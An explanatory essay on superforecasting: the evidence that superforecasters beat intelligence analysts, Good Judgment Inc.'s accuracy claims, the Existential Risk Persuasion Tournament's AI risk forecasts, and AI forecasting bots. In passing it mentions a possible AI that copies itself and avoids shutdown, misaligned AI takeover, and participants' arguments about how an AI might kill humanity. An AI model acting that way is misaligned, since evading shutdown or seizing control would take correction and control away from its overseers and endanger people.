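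It is also unclear how well the ICPM measured expertise. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in the comments on Arb's review that analysts specialise, while the market covered everything, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Some analysts may also have treated the market as a game or a break from work. One analyst told Samotin and colleagues that he thought its users were "bored" people "who did not have an actual job".

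Written reports are closer to analysts' usual work. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared 41 of these reports with the ICPM and found the market more accurate. But the reports expressed likelihoods in words, so the researchers asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and estimates from readers who were better forecasters made the reports look more accurate. The results may therefore reflect the readers' own skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

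### What the review concluded

Technicalities and colleagues are 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They call the first result almost trivial because forecasters take more interest in current affairs. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and many were poor. Some used experts who had goals besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of that work compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

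The review took about two weeks of work and describes most of its conclusions as uncertain. It gives a one-in-three chance that becoming a top forecaster is not very hard, and that an expert with basic training who forecasts regularly would match the best forecasters. If so, superforecasters and experts are less like rival groups than the popular story implies.

Good Judgment Inc. largely accepted the criticism. In its reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and they admit that imprecise language on its website added to the confusion. They still defend the methods. In the tournament's fourth season, the superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the poll formula that had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% a year earlier. If both results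 hold generally, a market of superforecasters would have beaten the market of analysts by a wide margin.

That is a better argument than the original claim because it compares one market with another. But it combines results from different years and different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. Better data of the same kind still wouldn't show whether generalists beat specialists, because the project chose its superforecasters for their accuracy, while the ICPM was open to any analyst who wanted to take part. Even a true 30% gap could simply mean that selecting people by their track record improves accuracy. A fairer test would compare superforecasters with the most accurate 2% of analysts, but nobody has published one.

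Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, replied under the review that most of the research it covered did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. His position is sensible, though more modest than the company's marketing.

### Forecasting as a business

Good Judgment Inc. started in 2015, when the tournament ended, and employs many of the original superforecasters along with newer recruits. It sells custom forecasts, training and FutureFirst, a tool for following the superforecasters' predictions. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a free site where anyone can make forecasts and see their scores.

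The company publishes a good deal about its accuracy, but outsiders can check only part of it. The members of the public in Karvetski's white paper came from Good Judgment Open and had answered, on average, fewer than three of the questions each, so beating them is weak evidence of how superforecasters compare with experts. Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, a March 2026 copy of the company's track-record page, still says that "Good Judgment" was over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. That claim is defensible, but it appears under a heading that says superforecasters have beaten all head-to-head competitors. The page also lists a win over "client experts" in forecasting a new administration's policies, but Leech says this was not really a comparison with experts.

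Forecasts of interest rates are easier to check, because anyone can look up the prices of futures, contracts whose value depends on future rates. These prices are also a demanding benchmark, since they reflect professionals' financial bets. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that Joel Suss of the *Financial Times* found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures at predicting the US Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024–2025. In December 2025, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* said the company was on course to be about twice as accurate as both futures and the prediction market Polymarket for the year.

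In early 2026 the company published a fuller comparison with Polymarket, covering 25 meetings of four central banks. In *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, Karvetski reports that superforecasters had the better score on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts. Averaged by meeting, their Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126. This is weaker evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would be, because all the forecasts for a meeting share one outcome, and central banks often make similar decisions at similar times. Still, together with the *Financial Times* figures, it is some of the best public evidence that superforecasters can beat well-informed professionals, at least on one narrow kind of question.

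### Why the agencies barely used it

The US intelligence agencies paid for all this research but made almost no use of it. One official estimated that analysts cited the ICPM in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. The agencies did circulate the project's training materials, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report.

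Part of the trouble was that no office wanted to run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided its job was to develop new techniques, not to operate them. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles like this or said analysts had nothing to gain professionally from using the forecasts. Some thought the market could even hurt analysts, because it gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's and left a record of who had been wrong.

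Fourteen pointed to a lack of interest among the people who read intelligence reports. One argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". This is a serious objection to the project's whole approach, since a tournament can only use questions with clear answers. Those may not be the questions policymakers most need to think about, and a more accurate formula would not change that.

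Twelve interviewees said that analysts and officials didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of methods they couldn't follow. These counts are a rough guide, because the researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. The counts also come from answers to a question about how to make such programmes permanent, which is not quite the same as asking why this one failed.

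Many interviewees thought a senior official could have changed everything by asking to see the forecasts. Sixty per cent supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. One opponent expected such a rule to "incentivize checking a box".

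## How did superforecasting reach rationalists, effective altruists and people worried about AI?

The intelligence agencies made little use of the forecasts they had paid for, but two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists, took a keener interest in Tetlock's work. Rationalists, who met mainly through blogs such as Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, try to reason better by studying common mental errors and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

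### The first readers

The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, began writing at Overcoming Bias in November 2006, according to his biography on Midas Oracle. At about the same time he became a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks. An early post on the blog, *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, summarised Tetlock's 2005 book. The post was almost certainly by the programmer Hal Finney, since whoever wrote it had also made a fox-and-hedgehog test that Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) credits to Finney.

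Finney thought the most striking result in Tetlock's data was that the statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters could hardly explain 20%. He wondered why anyone used human experts for such questions. He also took his own test and scored as a weak hedgehog, which he attributed to his hope that "some magic tool", perhaps prediction markets, could make sense of human affairs.

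In 2011 Gardner and Tetlock argued for forecasting tournaments in the online magazine Cato Unbound, and Hanson replied that most people aren't interested in how accurate predictions are. The agencies' later neglect of their own market suggests he had a point. In August 2011 he announced on Overcoming Bias that his university, George Mason, was hosting DAGGRE, one of the Good Judgment Project's rivals in the ACE tournament. DAGGRE's volunteers all saw the group's current probability for each question. Anyone could change it, and each change was scored on whether it moved the probability towards or away from the truth. This system is mathematically equivalent to a kind of prediction market. The team also added related questions, so that volunteers could forecast one event on the assumption that another had happened.

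Tetlock's team was recruiting from the same pool of people. A LessWrong post, *Test your forecasting ability, contribute to the science of human judgment*, advertised the project and asked, "Could that be any more LessWrong-esque?" A reader commented under another post, *Get paid to train your rationality*, that he was leading the project's public leader board with a Brier score of 0.18, and later added that someone had overtaken him. Jason Matheny, the official who ran ACE, also had ties to these circles, having studied the risk of human extinction before he joined IARPA.

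### What they took from the book

Tetlock's links to these communities grew after *Superforecasting* came out. Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, interviewed him for the podcast Rationally Speaking on 20 October 2015. They discussed how far skill at predicting politics or economics carries over to other subjects. Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist writers, reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, helped make a calibration training app and later funded some of Tetlock's research on AI.

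The doubtful comparison with intelligence analysts also reached effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, which gives them career advice, introduced Tetlock to its listeners as someone whose methods had beaten "thousands of people in the intelligence services with access to classified information".

In a 2019 report for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo examined the evidence more carefully to see what people forecasting AI should learn from the Good Judgment Project. He mainly recommended starting from base rates, a habit known as taking the outside view, far more often than comes naturally. He thought the gain could be large. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead, and an extra 200 days' warning of an important development in AI would be very valuable.

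Kokotajlo also warned that these results might not carry over to AI. The project's questions were mainly about geopolitics and looked a few years ahead at most. Tetlock concedes in *Superforecasting* that nobody has shown they can forecast politics or economics a decade ahead, beyond the obvious. But the questions were varied, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, so the skill looked fairly general.

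Tetlock had proposed approaching a large, vague question by forecasting smaller, precise ones whose answers would be evidence about it. This settles a dispute only if both sides can find smaller questions whose answers would change their minds. Tetlock and his colleagues later looked for such questions about AI and had trouble finding any.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose best-known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). His team advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, as a way to team superforecasters with specialists. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. A summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute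 swaps the 89 and the 80, but that must be a slip, because it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on questions beyond 2030 the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those whose predictions were closest scored best. Some evidence suggests that people who do this well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether the same is true for long-range ones.

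The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
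| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reported that experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all threats combined, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Still, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

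The experts' column is not a reliable guide to what AI experts in general believe. It comes from about 30 people. Across all subjects, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who volunteer to spend months debating existential risk probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

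The tiny probabilities may also partly reflect how the question was worded. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute staff member expected superforecasters to be much less sensitive to the wording, which is plausible, but the XPT did not test this.

The reciprocal scoring results are only weak evidence for the sceptics. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters have spent years discussing forecasts with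 each other, so they may just know what their friends think.

Not all successful forecasters agree that the risk is low. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that Samotsvety, a small group with a strong forecasting record, had estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover might not kill anyone, so this isn't directly comparable with the XPT's 2.13%, but the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

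### Why the debate changed so few minds

The tournament was meant to get people to persuade each other, but it mostly failed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high estimates listed possible means, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also expected people to hand critical systems over to AI because it would be much more efficient, while the other side thought people would consider this too risky.

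Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could embarrass them with a score for a forecast about 2100. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

In comments on the institute's announcement, participants suggested more mundane reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also never got to know his teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls.

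In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again under better conditions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

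Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The institute had asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

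The two groups barely differed on whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%.

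The two groups disagreed because they started from different base rates. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Forecasters trained in Tetlock's method learn to start with a class of similar past events, but the method can't determine which class an unprecedented event belongs to.

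### Scoring the forecasts on AI progress

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
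|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single error, expecting language models to improve too slowly, could have caused all four results, so they count less against the superforecasters than four independent mistakes would. The experts did not do well on these questions either. On green technology, where progress was disappointing, their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In these examples the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate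 than the experts' on energy but less accurate on AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Participants' accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk, so the scores don't show whom to believe about extinction.

They do matter for one step in the argument, which is how soon advanced AI will arrive. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave 9%. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The survey also included a question about how dangerous AI would be if AGI did arrive by then.

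| Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The overall figures differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered the survey. Assuming early AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate, but it only reduces the ratio of the experts' estimate to theirs from about nine to six. So if superforecasters were too slow to see AGI coming, their published risk estimate is probably too low by their own reasoning, though a corrected estimate would still be well below the experts'. The remaining gap comes from the groups' different views on what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test.

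Their long-range forecasts also didn't fit together very well. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a model that uses trends in computing power, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' own forecasts of these trends, her model gave about a 35% chance that it would arrive by 2070. When the institute asked them directly about transformative AI, defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a year, they gave a 3.75% chance. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

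Tetlock and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that there are "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve" when events are rare or unprecedented.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems were learning to forecast during the same period that superforecasters were making predictions about AI. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated from data such as economic statistics and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters and that a few top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the AI systems.

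The institute responded that month with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and its method resembles a superforecaster's. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, but overall the two were statistically indistinguishable. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time.

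The comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complained about this "frozen human baseline". The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is fair. Top forecasters now use AI for research, and today's superforecasters may well be better than those of 2024. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

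The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best bots in the same season. A negative score means the bots lost.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
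| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap of 0.26 points is far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the two sides are equal. In the spring, Metaculus calculated that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a bot lead of about 2.4 points to a professional lead of about 4.9. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so choosing the right bots matters a great deal, much as choosing the right volunteers did for the Good Judgment Project.

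Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August 2026. He argues that human forecasters often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Bots still have trouble opening some web pages and are sometimes overconfident. He expects their largest effect to be on how people use forecasts. Decision makers seldom learn what to do from a probability alone, and an AI could also explain what would make the event more or less likely and work through the alternatives, which is usually too slow and expensive with a panel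 of humans.
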